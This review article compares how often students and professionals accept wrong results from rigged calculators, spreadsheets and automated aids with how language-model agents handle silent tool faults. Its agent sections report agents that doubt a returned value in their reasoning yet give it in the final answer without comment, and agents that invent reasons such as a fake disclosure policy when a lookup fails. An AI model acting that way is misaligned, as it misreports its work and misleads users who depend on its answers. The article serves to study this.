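# How often people accept wrong calculator and instrument results, and how language-model agents compare

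## What counts as accepting a faulty result, and when is it a mistake?

Accepting a faulty tool result means using a wrong value from a calculator, an instrument or a computer program in one's own answer. For example, a student types 1994 − 1942 into a calculator, the calculator shows 60 instead of 52, and the student writes 60. The example comes from *When calculators lie* (2019), in which LaCour, Cantú and Davis gave undergraduates an on-screen calculator that added 15% to the answers on certain problems. Most of the students who used it on this problem showed no sign of doubt. They could have caught the error without a second calculator, because a number ending in 4 minus a smaller number ending in 2 must end in 2.

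Psychologists have studied these errors for decades, mostly in aviation and medicine, where people use automated aids. More recently, computer scientists have run similar experiments on language models that use tools. Both groups corrupt a tool on purpose and record what its user does next. But their measures differ, and "override" has nearly opposite meanings in the two literatures.

### Tool calls, loud faults and silent faults

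A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, define an AI agent as a system that can carry out complex tasks, use tools and interact with its environment with little or no human oversight. A language-model agent is an AI agent built around a language model. It works through a task in several steps and can use software such as calculators, code executors and search engines.

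Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, explains in *How tool use works* that a model uses these tools by writing a structured request (the tool call). Other code carries out the request, and the result (the tool return) goes back into the conversation for the model to read. For example, the model requests the weather in San Francisco from a weather service and receives the text "15 degrees". It has access to a description of the tool and the returned text, but not to the tool's workings. The student, who has a keypad and a display, is in much the same position.

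Some faults come with an explicit error signal. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* explains that if a weather service is down, the developer can return the connection error with a flag that marks it as an error. The Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting models to tools, has an equivalent flag, which its documentation page *Errors* describes as something the model reads and recovers from. A calculator shows an error message when someone divides by zero.

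A silent fault is a wrong result that arrives in normal form with no error message, as when a weather service returns "15 degrees" on a day when it is 25. *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) called such errors "silent" and tested models with a broken calculator. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) also distinguished these errors from loud faults, but in longer tasks. Its loud faults were time-outs, missing tools and renamed parameters, while its quiet fault changed the content of a result but kept its type and shape, for instance by shifting a number by 20 to 60 percent.

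Silent faults also occur when no experimenter has planted them. For *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent plausible but slightly wrong requests to 15 public research APIs, the interfaces through which programs query databases. Eleven of the APIs failed silently on at least one request. Typically, the database ignored a misnamed filter, counted every record, and returned that count with a success code, and one count was 691 times too large.

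The term's meaning varies between papers. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of a collection of scientific tools, also counts incomplete or ambiguous returns if the call appears to succeed and nobody discloses the limitation. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) use the term "unsignalled" failures and include a return that reports success but has the word "REDACTED" where the value should be. This is a rather different test from the calculator's 60, which looks like an answer, because a reader can see that a redacted field doesn't hold one.

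### Acceptance, suspicion and false alarms

Researchers who study agents use the term "adoption rate" for how often an agent accepts a faulty result. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the share of cases in which the agent's final answer contains the corrupted content, out of all cases in which a tool returned that content. This excludes cases in which the agent never received the false value and so could not have accepted it.

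A high adoption rate does not by itself show too much trust, because an agent that searches the web for a fact it lacks has nothing better to go on than the search result. Yang and colleagues therefore also measure the override rate, which is the adoption rate on items that the model answers correctly without the tool in at least two of three separate attempts. When the model adopts a faulty result on one of these items, it replaces an answer that it could usually produce alone.

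In the calculator studies, by contrast, a student "overrides" the calculator by entering the correct answer after seeing its wrong one. So a high override rate is a bad sign in an agent but a good sign in students.

LaCour and colleagues counted a student as suspicious on a problem if the student either overrode the calculator in this sense or typed in the whole calculation at least twice. A student could therefore be suspicious and still accept a faulty result. The rigged calculator repeated its error every time, so a student who retyped the subtraction, saw 60 again and wrote 60 was counted as suspicious but had also accepted the fault. A student who paused, made a rough mental estimate and then wrote 60 without retyping the calculation was not counted as suspicious.

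Any measure of how often people doubt wrong results should be paired with how often they doubt correct ones, because someone who distrusts every result will catch every fault but gain nothing from the tool. Only 1.67% of the students with a working calculator re-entered the subtraction, so re-entry was a fairly reliable sign that a student had noticed something. The corresponding measure for agents is noisier. Kraishan had a language model read each return with the agent's next words and judge whether the agent had treated the return as a problem. Agents did so in 58.8% of trials with a quiet fault, but also in 26.8% of trials in which the call had worked. The difference of 32 percentage points is a better estimate than the 58.8% of how much the fault itself changed the agents' behaviour.

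Automation bias is one proposed explanation for why people accept faulty results. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, quotes a definition from the psychologist Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The definition covers omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the aid gave no alert, and commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong output. Writing down 60 is a commission error, but automation bias may not be the cause. The student may have been in a hurry, or may have doubted the result and found no way to settle the doubt. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) similarly argue that the word "over-reliance" can misdescribe why people err with computer support and so lead to remedies, such as more training, that miss some of the causes.

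### Noticing, correcting and reporting

A user of a faulty tool can notice the fault, correct it, and tell someone about it. Studies need to measure these separately, because each can happen without the others.

More students acted on the fault than reported it. Twenty of those who used the rigged calculator for the subtraction re-checked or overrode its answer of 60. But when an on-screen box invited feedback at the end of the study, only 4 of the 120 students in the rigged conditions mentioned any suspicion. The invitation was general, so the low count partly reflects what people think is worth mentioning. Still, a researcher relying only on this feedback would have missed most of the doubt.

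Agents often notice a faulty result but don't correct it. When Dip and colleagues attached an explicit warning to counts that had failed a consistency check, the agents' stated confidence fell to 0.43, compared with 1.00 on fault-free runs, so they had noticed the warning. In a run with an earlier version of the check, agents still reported the suspect count in 64.4% of the cases that carried a warning. Yang and colleagues found that some agents questioned a returned value in their written reasoning, and even stated the correct one, but then gave the corrupted value in their final answer without comment.

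One group of models can also notice faults less often than another but change course more often. Kraishan compared reasoning models, which produce intermediate working before they answer, with ordinary models from the same families. After a fault, the reasoning models were 9.3 percentage points less likely to treat the result as a problem but 10.4 points more likely to change their next action. They were no more likely to recover the task. However, Kraishan's measure of noticing depends on what an agent writes, so an agent that silently worked around a fault would count as not having noticed it.

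Reporting matters most where correction is impossible. Sethi and colleagues asked for values that only a tool could supply, such as an account balance, and made the tool return something unusable. They then sorted the responses into four kinds:

- an honest report that the lookup had failed
- a refusal with an invented reason, such as a policy against disclosing balances
- a value with a warning attached
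- a value with no warning

A test that scores only correct answers gives zero to both an honest report and an invented balance, even though the difference matters considerably to the account holder.

### When is trusting the tool right?

Relying on a tool usually helps. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, correct computer support cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect support raised them by 86.6%. If both percentages apply to the same baseline and all errors are equally serious, the support reduces errors overall when it is right more than about 60% of the time. Similarly, in *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, people with a decision aid missed events because they had the aid, but did modestly better on all the events where it did not fail.

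A small calculation shows why a sensible user may side with a tool even against their own answer. Suppose that a tool is right 99% of the time, that the user's own exact answer is right 90% of the time, and that their errors are independent. Suppose too that when both are wrong, they give different wrong answers. Four things can then happen, with these probabilities:

| | User right | User wrong |
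|---|---|---|
| **Tool right** | 0.891 | 0.099 |
| **Tool wrong** | 0.009 | 0.001 |

The tool and user disagree in every case except the top-left one, and these cases have a total probability of 0.109. When they disagree, the tool is right with probability 0.099/0.109, or about 91%. A person who always preferred their own answer then would be right only about 8% of the time.

Now suppose the user has a rough estimate instead of an exact answer. The estimate is a range that contains the correct answer 99.9% of the time, whether or not the tool is wrong, and every wrong result from the tool falls outside it. A result can then fall outside the range either because the tool is wrong (probability 0.01) or because the tool is right but the range misses the correct answer (0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00099). In such cases, the probability that the tool is wrong is 0.01/0.01099, again about 91%, so this time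 the user should reject the result.

The tool is equally good in both examples. What changes is how often the user's check would condemn a correct result. Write *f* for the tool's fault rate, *d* for the share of faults that the check catches, and *a* for the check's false-alarm rate. When the check fails, the probability that the tool is wrong is

*fd* / (*fd* + (1 − *f*)*a*).

Both examples have *f* = 0.01 and *d* = 1, but *a* is 0.10 for the exact answer and 0.001 for the rough estimate. At these values of *f* and *d*, a failed check makes a fault more likely than not only if *a* is below about 0.01. A reliable rough estimate can therefore be better grounds for rejecting a result than an unreliable exact calculation.

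How well the range check works depends a good deal on the assumed size of the faults. If only half the faults fell outside the range, a result outside it would still be wrong about 83% of the time, so rejecting it would still be sound, but the other half of the faults would pass. The fault in the opening case could pass this way. Rounding gives 1990 − 1940 = 50, so a user who allows ten either way will accept 60, although the last digit shows that it is wrong. Sun and colleagues combine the two kinds of check in an example where the product of 120 and 131 should be somewhere around 10,000 and end in zero. The exact product is 15,720, so the range has to be wide. They also point out that a deviation needs correcting only when it is large enough to harm the task. A calculator that shows 563.83 for 6,766 ÷ 12 has dropped some decimals, but the difference is too small to matter when splitting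 a tuition bill.

The estimate may also not be independent of the calculation. If a user misreads a number and uses it both in the estimate and on the keypad, the two results will agree, but their agreement is very little evidence that the answer is correct.

The fault rate is the hardest quantity for a user to know. LaCour and colleagues' calculator gave wrong answers on two problems out of six. At that rate, the student whose exact answers are right 90% of the time should trust them over the calculator, which would be wrong in about 83% of disagreements. But the students did not know the rate, and they had years of experience with calculators that work. Accepting the faulty result in such an experiment always produces a wrong answer. It is a mistake of judgement only if the user had, or could easily have had, a check reliable enough to justify rejecting the result, as the student did for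 1994 − 1942.

### What a human baseline is for

A human baseline is a measurement of how people perform on the task set for an AI system. *BetterBench* (2024), an assessment of AI benchmarks, recommends one because it gives context for a model's score. If an agent accepts a third of the faulty results it receives, for example, nobody can tell whether that is unusual without a baseline. The agent has an unusual weakness if people in the same situation accept a tenth of the faulty results, but a common one if they accept most of them.

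A comparison between people and agents is only as good as the match between their tests. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) says people should get the same tasks, instructions, response format and access to tools as the system. *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology* (2023) says researchers should specify which population they mean, since undergraduates and accountants may respond quite differently to a wrong total. Where the tests differ, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological capabilities, calls for reporting the differences and the uncertainty of the human figure. Even closely matched tests measure performance, which *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025), drawing on earlier work in psychology, distinguishes from competence. For example, the student who wrote 60 could very probably subtract 1942 from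 1994 on paper.

A baseline does not set a standard of good performance. LaCour and colleagues' students took part for course credit, and wrong answers had no consequences for them. An error rate that is ordinary among them could be intolerable in an agent that handles prescriptions or payments. The same acceptance rate can also reflect different quality of judgement, because the right amount of trust depends on how reliably the user can check the result. An agent that subtracts four-digit numbers almost without error has less excuse for passing on the 60 than a student who often makes mistakes.

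## How often do people accept wrong answers from a calculator?

People usually accept a wrong answer from a calculator unless it is absurd. The most detailed evidence comes from three studies by LaCour and colleagues of 482 undergraduates, 362 of whom had a rigged calculator. Between 39% and 93% of the students who saw a wrong answer showed no sign of doubt, depending on the problem and the size of the error. Some older experiments suggest that even people who notice a conflict tend to blame themselves for it.

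### Three studies with a rigged calculator

In their first study, LaCour and colleagues told 240 students at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette that they were helping to pilot a tutoring program. The students had no time limit. They answered 28 questions that measured their numeracy (how well they understood and used numbers) and solved six arithmetic problems with an optional on-screen calculator. The calculator worked properly for half of the students. For the other 120, it added 15% to the results of the third and fifth problems and rounded them to whole numbers. The first two problems let everyone get used to a working calculator.

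The third problem was 1994 − 1942. Half of the students saw only the subtraction, while the other half had to work out how old a grandmother born in 1942 would be in 1994. The fifth problem was 6,766 ÷ 12. In the story version, students had to find the cost per credit hour for a student who had paid $6,766 in tuition for four classes of three credit hours each. The answer is 563.83, but the rigged calculator showed 648. Half of the students also had to wait four seconds for each of the calculator's answers.

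Very few students showed suspicion, so the researchers looked for a larger error by piloting errors of 30%, 60%, 90% and 120% with 61 people. Only the largest made much difference. In the second study, with 120 students at Texas Tech University, the calculator therefore inflated answers by 120%, which made the grandmother 114 years old and the price of a credit hour about $1,240. This study had no delay, but it added two problems with different kinds of error. For −9 × −7, the calculator reversed the sign and showed −63. For 0.5 × 0.9, it added 3 and showed 3.45. Students could reject both answers without calculating, because two negative numbers have a positive product and two positive numbers below 1 have a product below 1.

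The third study repeated the second with 122 more Texas Tech students, but this time the researchers promised $5 gift cards to 12 students drawn at random from the top 15% of performers.

The table shows how many students were suspicious, meaning they overrode the displayed answer or retyped the calculation. It includes only students who typed the full problem into the calculator, since the others never saw the wrong answer.

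| Problem | Correct answer | Displayed answer | Suspicious students, no prize | Suspicious students, prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 − 1942 | 52 | 60 | 20 of 94 (21.3%) | – |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 | 563.83 | 648 | 8 of 109 (7.3%) | – |
| 1994 − 1942 | 52 | 114 | 53 of 87 (60.9%) | 53 of 96 (55.2%) |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 | 563.83 | about 1,240 | 16 of 110 (14.5%) | 28 of 94 (29.8%) |
| −9 × −7 | 63 | −63 | 42 of 72 (58.3%) | 29 of 75 (38.7%) |
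| 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.45 | 3.45 | 26 of 99 (26.3%) | 36 of 94 (38.3%) |

Two percentages in the prize column differ from the published ones. The paper gives 53 of 96 as 52.21%, but it is 55.2%, and 28 of 94 as 38.30%, but it is 29.8%. The first error seems to have been repeated in Times Higher Education's *Students fail to spot simple calculator errors* (2019), which reported that 47% of students did not suspect an age of 114. The counts give 39% without the prize and 45% with it.

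The problems were not hard for students with a working calculator. In the first study, 97.5% of the control group got the subtraction right and 86.7% got the division right.

These figures measure suspicion, and the acceptance rate is probably higher than the share of students who showed none. When the calculator gave 60, 74 of 94 students (79%) neither retyped the problem nor entered the correct answer, 52, and they almost certainly wrote down what the calculator showed. Some of the other 20 may also have accepted 60 after retyping the subtraction and seeing it again, but the published counts do not separate them from the students who entered 52. The acceptance rate for this problem is therefore between 79% and 100%.

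The acceptance rate was lower among all students than among calculator users. In the second study, 48 of the 120 students did not use the calculator for −9 × −7, and many of them presumably knew the answer. The 30 users who showed no suspicion of the calculator's answer, −63, were a quarter of the whole group.

Students were also much more likely to report a suspicion in the feedback box at the end when the errors were larger. Only 4 of 120 did so when the error was 15%, compared with 47 of 120 for the larger errors without the prize and 54 of 122 with it. Since many students were willing to report blatant errors there, reluctance to complain doesn't fully explain the silence in the first study.

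### What made students more suspicious?

More numerate students were more likely to show suspicion in all three studies. For the subtraction and division problems, LaCour and colleagues estimate that a student who scored about 4.5 points (one standard deviation) higher than another on the 28 questions had 1.7 to 2.9 times the odds of showing suspicion, depending on the study. But numerate students used the calculator just as often as the others, even for problems like −9 × −7. Only three students across the three studies never used it.

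When the error was 120%, students who read the problems as stories were much more suspicious than students who saw bare numbers, both with and without the prize. When it was 15%, the difference was not significant. A likely reason is that the smaller error made the grandmother 60, which is an ordinary age, while the larger one made her 114, which would make her one of the oldest people in the world. The analysis pooled this problem with the one about the price of a credit hour, and few undergraduates would know at once that $1,240 is too much, so the benefit of stories may come largely from the grandmother problem.

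When LaCour and colleagues compared the studies, they found no significant evidence that students who saw a bare subtraction were more suspicious of 114 than of 60. The estimate is imprecise, however, and the larger error could have roughly tripled the odds of suspicion among these students. The studies also used students at different universities. Still, a larger error seems to help much less when users have no knowledge of the subject to check the answer against.

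Students were also much less suspicious of wrong answers to the harder problem, the division, than to the subtraction, at both sizes of error. This makes sense if people detect errors by comparing the calculator's answer with their own rough estimate. Most students can estimate 1994 − 1942 in their heads, but fewer can estimate 6,766 ÷ 12.

The four-second delay made no detectable difference. LaCour and colleagues had hoped that students would start working out the answer while they waited. They point out that Walsh and Anderson, who did find in an earlier experiment that delay affected people's use of a calculator, paid participants according to their speed. LaCour's students had no reason to hurry, so they may not have minded the wait. The result is weak evidence that delays have no effect, because so few students showed suspicion that the study could have missed even a doubling of the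 odds of suspicion.

The prize seems to have made students try harder without making them more suspicious. They averaged 16.6 points on the numeracy questions, compared with 14.4 in the two earlier studies. Some of that gain could come from the difference between universities, since the earlier average includes the Louisiana students. Across the four faulty problems, students showed suspicion in 146 of 359 cases with the prize (41%) and in 137 of 368 cases without it (37%). The rate was higher with the prize on two problems and lower on the other two.

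Surprisingly, students who showed suspicion of the wrong answer on the subtraction problem used the calculator about as often on the next three problems as students who did not. They may have taken the wrong answer for their own typing mistake or a one-off error.

### The "passive threshold"

LaCour and colleagues explain their results by distinguishing deliberate from automatic evaluation of a calculator's answer. Deliberate evaluation includes making a rough estimate before calculating, which earlier research they cite found that students almost never do. Automatic evaluation happens when something about the answer looks wrong and catches the user's attention. They call this automatic capture of attention the "passive threshold". On this account, most users don't check the answer, and they notice an error only if it is odd enough to interrupt them.

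The results from students offered the prize are the best evidence for this view. If students caught errors mainly by deliberate checking, trying harder should have helped them catch more. These students scored better on the numeracy questions but were not significantly more suspicious of the calculator. The effect of the grandmother story also fits, because people can notice that an age of 114 is odd without deciding to check it.

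LaCour and colleagues expected answers that break a basic rule, such as a negative product of two negative numbers, to draw more attention than answers that are merely too large, but they found no such pattern. Without the prize, about as many students were suspicious of −63 as of 114. They concluded that how difficult a problem is and how concretely it is worded matter more than the type of error.

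It is similarly puzzling that most students accepted the answer of 60. Earlier experiments had shown that people are sensitive to simple rules about results, such as that a multiple of 5 must end in 5 or 0, and the last digit of 60 breaks a rule of this kind. LaCour and colleagues suggest that students may lack this number sense for some problems, or may have it but use it less when using a calculator. They did not test how the same students judged the same wrong answers without a calculator, so their results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

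A more basic weakness is that the studies don't measure the threshold separately from the suspicion it is supposed to explain, so one can always say that a missed error fell below the threshold. Numerate students may have caught more errors because they noticed wrong answers without trying, or because they deliberately made more rough estimates. The studies also count students as suspicious only if they act. A student who was briefly puzzled by 648 and then moved on may have crossed the threshold for noticing but not the one for acting. Asking students to think aloud, or recording how long they paused over a wrong answer, would help separate these possibilities.

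It's also unclear whether doubting the calculator once makes a person more alert afterwards. In the second study, students who had doubted it on the subtraction or division were not significantly more likely to doubt it on the two later problems. The analysis of the prize study did find a link, but its estimates look unreliable because it also found a very large difference in suspicion between −9 × −7 and 0.5 × 0.9, although the raw rates were 38.7% and 38.3%.

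LaCour offered Times Higher Education a broader explanation: today's students have had less practice calculating by hand, and people with access to a powerful technology can mistake what it adds for their own ability. This may be true, but the three studies do not test it. All the participants were undergraduates, and according to the paper, a controlled experiment on whether calculators have eroded mathematical skill would be prohibitive or impossible.

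### When people notice the conflict

The earliest known experiment with a rigged calculator was by Reys, Bestgen, Rybolt and Wyatt (1980). According to Craghead (1991), in *An Investigation into the Effect of Motivation on Learning Computational Estimation*, they selected students and adults who were good at estimating and told them to check their estimates on a calculator wired to give incorrect answers. The participants usually accepted the calculator's answer and assumed that their own estimate was wrong.

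This second-hand summary gives no counts, so it indicates the direction of the result but not the rate. In the same review of research, Craghead cites a 1982 article by the same four researchers for the strategies of good estimators and for the finding that many students calculate an exact answer and then round it, but not for the rigged calculator. The available account of another such experiment, Glasgow and Reys's *The authority of the calculator in the minds of college students* (1998), is even less detailed. LaCour and colleagues cite it as earlier work on how far highly numerate people defer to calculators, but don't give its results.

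Even so, the 1980 experiment adds something the later studies lack, because its good estimators had their own answers to compare with the calculator's. LaCour and colleagues' students mostly had no answer of their own when the calculator showed them a wrong one. The good estimators had just been told to compare the two answers and had what they needed to catch the error, but they usually drew the wrong conclusion from the comparison.

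This can be consistent with the finding that numerate students were more suspicious, because students who retyped the subtraction and still wrote 60 also counted as suspicious. Numeracy may make people more likely to notice a conflict without making them much more likely to trust their own judgment over the calculator's answer.

A survey reported in *What to Trust*, by McCulloch, Kenney and Keene, gives some support to this idea. It covered 111 high-school students taking Advanced Placement calculus, a college-level course, at four schools in the north-eastern United States. The researchers asked them to imagine that they had solved a problem on their own, checked it with a graphing calculator and got a different answer, and then to say which answer they would trust and why.

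Sixty students (54%) said they would trust the calculator, and 39 (35%) said they would trust their own work. The other 12 did not choose. The choice was not significantly associated with gender, the teacher's rating of the student's ability, or how comfortable the student was with the calculator. Since all these students had reached a calculus course, their abilities may have differed too little to affect the choice.

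The most common reason students gave for their choice, mentioned by 58 of the 111, was the possibility of a careless mistake, and it led to opposite choices. Students who trusted the calculator said they often slip up when working by hand, while those who trusted themselves said they often press the wrong button or leave out a bracket. Both groups thus saw human error as the likely cause. A few students described the calculator as fallible, for example because it produced strange answers with trigonometric functions, but 13 of those who trusted it gave its accuracy as a reason.

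Students' confidence was a poor indicator of their ability. Five students trusted the calculator because they doubted their own mathematics, yet their teachers counted three of them among the strong students. Six trusted themselves because they were confident, but their teachers placed none of them in the top group. The numbers are tiny, but they suggest that some students who deferred to the calculator had less reason to than they thought.

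Forty-three students, some of whom also mentioned careless mistakes, said they would check their work, often before settling on an answer. It is hard to know how many would, since people may not do what they say they would. McCulloch and colleagues also note that their question did not specify whether the conflict arose in an exam, in class or at home, so students may have pictured different situations. Nearly half of the 111 students did not side with the calculator, whereas only about a fifth of users in the first rigged-calculator study showed any suspicion of 60. However, the survey told students there was a conflict, while users in the experiment had to notice it themselves.

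### Is it reasonable to trust the calculator?

When LaCour and colleagues' results came out, a commentary in The Conversation, a website where academics write about research, defended the students. It argued that they had nothing to lose by accepting a wrong answer and might have been more careful with a tax return or a loan application. It also argued that they had no reason to suspect a calculator, and that nobody has the time or energy to reconsider whether to trust every tool they use.

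The point about low stakes is plausible, and the prize only partly addresses it. Students who could win something tried harder but did not become noticeably more suspicious, so a simple lack of effort does not explain the results. But twelve $5 cards among 122 students averaged only 49 cents each, so this is weak evidence of how the same students would treat a wrong figure in their own tax return.

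The argument that people can trust calculators because they are reliable depends on what counts as a fault. Calculators almost never get a sum wrong. The Open University's *Rounding and estimation* says that they give the correct result for the information they receive, and that any errors are due to the operator. But because operators do make errors, the same course warns against "blind faith" in calculators and recommends a rough estimate as a check. A user deciding whether to believe the number on the display needs to know how often such numbers are wrong for any reason, including a mistyped digit or the wrong operation.

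By that standard, wrong answers are common. Roughly 15% of the students in the three studies did not know offhand how to calculate 15% of 21. In the second study, LaCour and colleagues also asked for the value of −5.25², and the calculator worked properly on this problem. By convention the square applies only to 5.25, so the answer is negative. Only 7 of 120 students got it right. Most of the others squared 5.25 correctly but gave the result the wrong sign.

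People can also do worse with a working calculator than without one. *Bridging knowing and proving in mathematics* (2014) reports that Guin and Trouche asked upper-secondary students for the limit of ln(*x*) + 10 sin(*x*) as *x* tends to infinity. The limit is infinity, because the logarithm keeps growing without bound while the sine term stays between −10 and 10. Five percent of students got this wrong without a graphing calculator and 25% with one. The calculator drew the curve correctly, but the logarithm grows so slowly that it does not reach 10 until *x* is about 22,000. On an ordinary graph, the swings of the sine term hide that growth, and students trusted what the graph seemed to show.

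Whether an odd-looking answer is probably wrong can depend on the assumed fault rate. Suppose that one in five wrong results looks impossible, but only one in a thousand correct results does. If we count only the calculator's own failures, and they affect one result in 10,000, an impossible-looking result is wrong only about 2% of the time, so the user's judgement is more likely to be at fault. If typing mistakes and wrong procedures raise the fault rate to 2.5%, the share of students who got the subtraction wrong with a working calculator, an impossible-looking result is wrong about 84% of the time. The good estimators who blamed themselves may have been assuming the first rate when the second was closer to the truth in everyday use.

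This also makes the students who retyped the problem look more reasonable. Retyping is the natural response to a suspected typing mistake, and with an ordinary calculator it would usually expose one. The rigged calculator repeated its error, so these students had ruled out the most likely cause and had to choose between their own doubt and a machine that, in their experience, does not miscalculate. Accepting 60 at that point was wrong but fairly understandable. However, they knew the program was still under development, which gave them a reason for caution that they would not have had with a pocket calculator.

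The wrong answer was harder to check in the credit-hour problem than in the age problem, so students had a better excuse for accepting it. To reject 648 as the price of a credit hour, a student had to think of something like 12 × 600 = 7,200, which is already more than the total bill. Few people do that for every division, and it would be harsh to call students careless for skipping it in an exercise with nothing at stake. An age of 114 looks wrong without any calculation, and anyone in doubt could add it to 1942 and get 2056. Yet about four in ten of the students who saw that answer did not seem to suspect it. Some of them saw only the subtraction, without the question about a grandmother's age, but they could still have noticed that two years in the same century cannot be more than 100 years apart.

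## Does expertise help people catch wrong spreadsheets, instruments and automated readings?

Expertise usually helps people catch wrong results, but experts still accept a large share of them. When researchers planted errors in a spreadsheet, professionals corrected 72% of them and students 58%. When a simulated AI system suggested the wrong category for a mammogram, very experienced radiologists chose the right one 45.5% of the time, compared with 19.8% for inexperienced radiologists. The benefit of experience is much less clear in aviation.

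### Spreadsheets with planted errors

A calculator shows only its answer, but a spreadsheet lets the user check every formula behind a total. To test how well people do this, researchers plant errors in a spreadsheet, ask participants to look for them, and count how many each person finds. Unlike the students with the rigged calculator, these participants know there are errors to find, so the experiments probably overstate how many errors people would catch in everyday use.

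People miss many spreadsheet errors. Panko's *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) reports an average detection rate of 60% across nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants. Panko's earlier review, *Thinking is Bad* (2008), gives 50% to 60% for people working alone, even though they inspect every formula. People are far better at writing formulas, which they get right 95% to 98% of the time.

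Proofreaders also have more trouble with errors that look plausible. They catch 85% to 95% of slips that produce a non-word, such as "ther" for "there", but only about 70% of those that produce another real word, such as "love" for "live". A wrong formula that returns a believable number is more like the second kind of slip, because the number doesn't look odd on its own.

*An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (Bishop and McDaid, 2008) gives the clearest comparison of professionals and students. Thirteen professionals and 34 second-year accounting and finance students received a workbook with 42 planted errors and had to correct any they found. The workbook had a payroll sheet, an office expenses sheet and a five-year projection. Eight of the professionals were accountants, and the others were financial analysts, software developers and an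 actuary.

| Type of error | Number planted | Corrected by professionals | Corrected by students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula (e.g. a sum over the wrong range) | 26 | 79% | 63% |
| Data entry (e.g. a number stored as text) | 8 | 68% | 63% |
| Rule violation (e.g. overtime for an ineligible employee) | 4 | 85% | 65% |
| Clerical (e.g. a spelling mistake) | 4 | 17% | 11% |
| All errors | 42 | 72% | 58% |

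Neither group cared much about the clerical errors, and most of the professionals thought them irrelevant. Excluding those four errors, the professionals corrected about 77% and the students about 63%. In an earlier experiment by Howe and Simkin with a very similar workbook, 228 students who had been told there might be spelling errors found 66% of the clerical errors. The errors people catch evidently depend a good deal on what they think they are looking for.

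The professionals were also faster, averaging 28 minutes compared with 36 for the students. A follow-up analysis, *Spreadsheet End-User Behaviour Analysis* (2008), found that their higher overall score was very unlikely to be due to chance. But there were only 13 professionals, and they may have been keener than most, since they had agreed to an emailed request.

The professionals did worse than the students on one of the simplest errors. A formula was supposed to show a warning when expenses exceeded 70,000, a limit stated on the sheet, but it used 7,000 instead. Only 38% of the professionals (5 of 13) corrected it, compared with 58% of the students. With so few professionals, the difference could easily be chance. Recordings of their activity show that nearly all of them opened the formula exactly twice, and nobody corrected it on the second visit. Bishop and McDaid suggest that the professionals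 understood the formula's logic at a glance and so didn't look closely at the number.

In another planted error, a formula in the projection took its value from the wrong cell of a different sheet. Five of the 13 professionals corrected it, and six more noticed it but put in a wrong replacement. Counting only correct repairs would give a detection rate of 38% for this error, although 85% of the professionals detected it.

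People who looked at more cells also corrected more errors. The number of cells a person inspected for more than 0.3 seconds accounted for about 64% of the variation in the number of errors corrected, so not looking at every cell is a plausible reason for missed errors. However, Bishop and McDaid also counted a cell as inspected if the person edited it. Correcting an error therefore automatically added to the inspection count, which explains some of the relationship.

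### Does experience with spreadsheets matter?

However, Panko reports that Galletta and colleagues (1993) found that people with more spreadsheet experience finished their inspection sooner but found no more errors. Bishop and McDaid think this may be because Galletta's participants rated their own expertise, whereas the professionals in their own study were known to use spreadsheets at work. This explanation is reasonable, since people who overrate their skill would make any difference between the groups harder to detect, but nobody has tested it by giving the same spreadsheet to both kinds of participant.

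Even experienced developers miss many spreadsheet errors. Panko describes an experiment by Anderson (2004) in which experienced spreadsheet developers searched for 14 errors of varying complexity. Fewer than 60% of the developers found even the simplest error. Half of the errors had detection rates below 40%, including three below 10%, and no participant found all 14.

Experience does not seem to help people much when they build spreadsheets, either. Panko and Sprague compared undergraduates, business students with little or no development experience, and business students with at least 250 hours of it. Panko's review *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) reports that the three groups' error rates did not differ significantly. It also cites a handbook by Swain and Guttman (1983) with similar results for other kinds of work: error rates stop falling appreciably after about six months in a job, and novices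 make at most twice as many errors as skilled workers, even under stress.

Bishop and McDaid's professionals may therefore have been better specifically at finding errors, or their knowledge of accounts may have helped them spot formulas that made no sense. The first explanation is a little more likely because the accounting students shared some of that knowledge. The professionals' advantage was 14 percentage points, and they still left more than a quarter of the errors uncorrected.

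Planted errors may also be easier or harder to find than errors people make naturally. Aurigemma and Panko avoided this problem in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) by using spreadsheets with natural errors. But their inspectors were undergraduates, so the study cannot show whether experts are better at finding such errors.

### Confidence is a poor guide

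People who build and check spreadsheets tend to be too sure of them. Panko writes that every empirical study has found overconfidence alongside many errors. Panko's explanation, which applies to experts as much as to novices, is that people remember the errors they fix but never find out about the ones they miss. A long career of catching errors can therefore increase someone's confidence without showing them how many they missed.

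Panko also draws on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's work on fast, intuitive thinking. When told that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and that the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, about half of people immediately answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. They feel as sure of their answer as they do when they subtract $800 from $1,000, because people can't tell how well founded a quick answer is from how it feels.

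The following calculation shows how misleading it can be to have caught most of the errors. Suppose that each formula has probability *e* of containing an error, that errors are independent, and that a final total depends on *n* formulas and is wrong if any of them is wrong. The probability of a wrong total is then

1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*.

Across 14 laboratory experiments in which a total of 967 participants built spreadsheets, Panko calculated an average error rate of 3.9% per cell. At that rate, a total that depends on 25 formulas is wrong 63% of the time, and one that depends on 100 is wrong 98% of the time. If an inspector then finds and fixes 60% of the errors, or about two or three per 100 formulas, the error rate falls to about 1.6% per formula, but the total that depends on 100 formulas is still wrong about 79% of the time.

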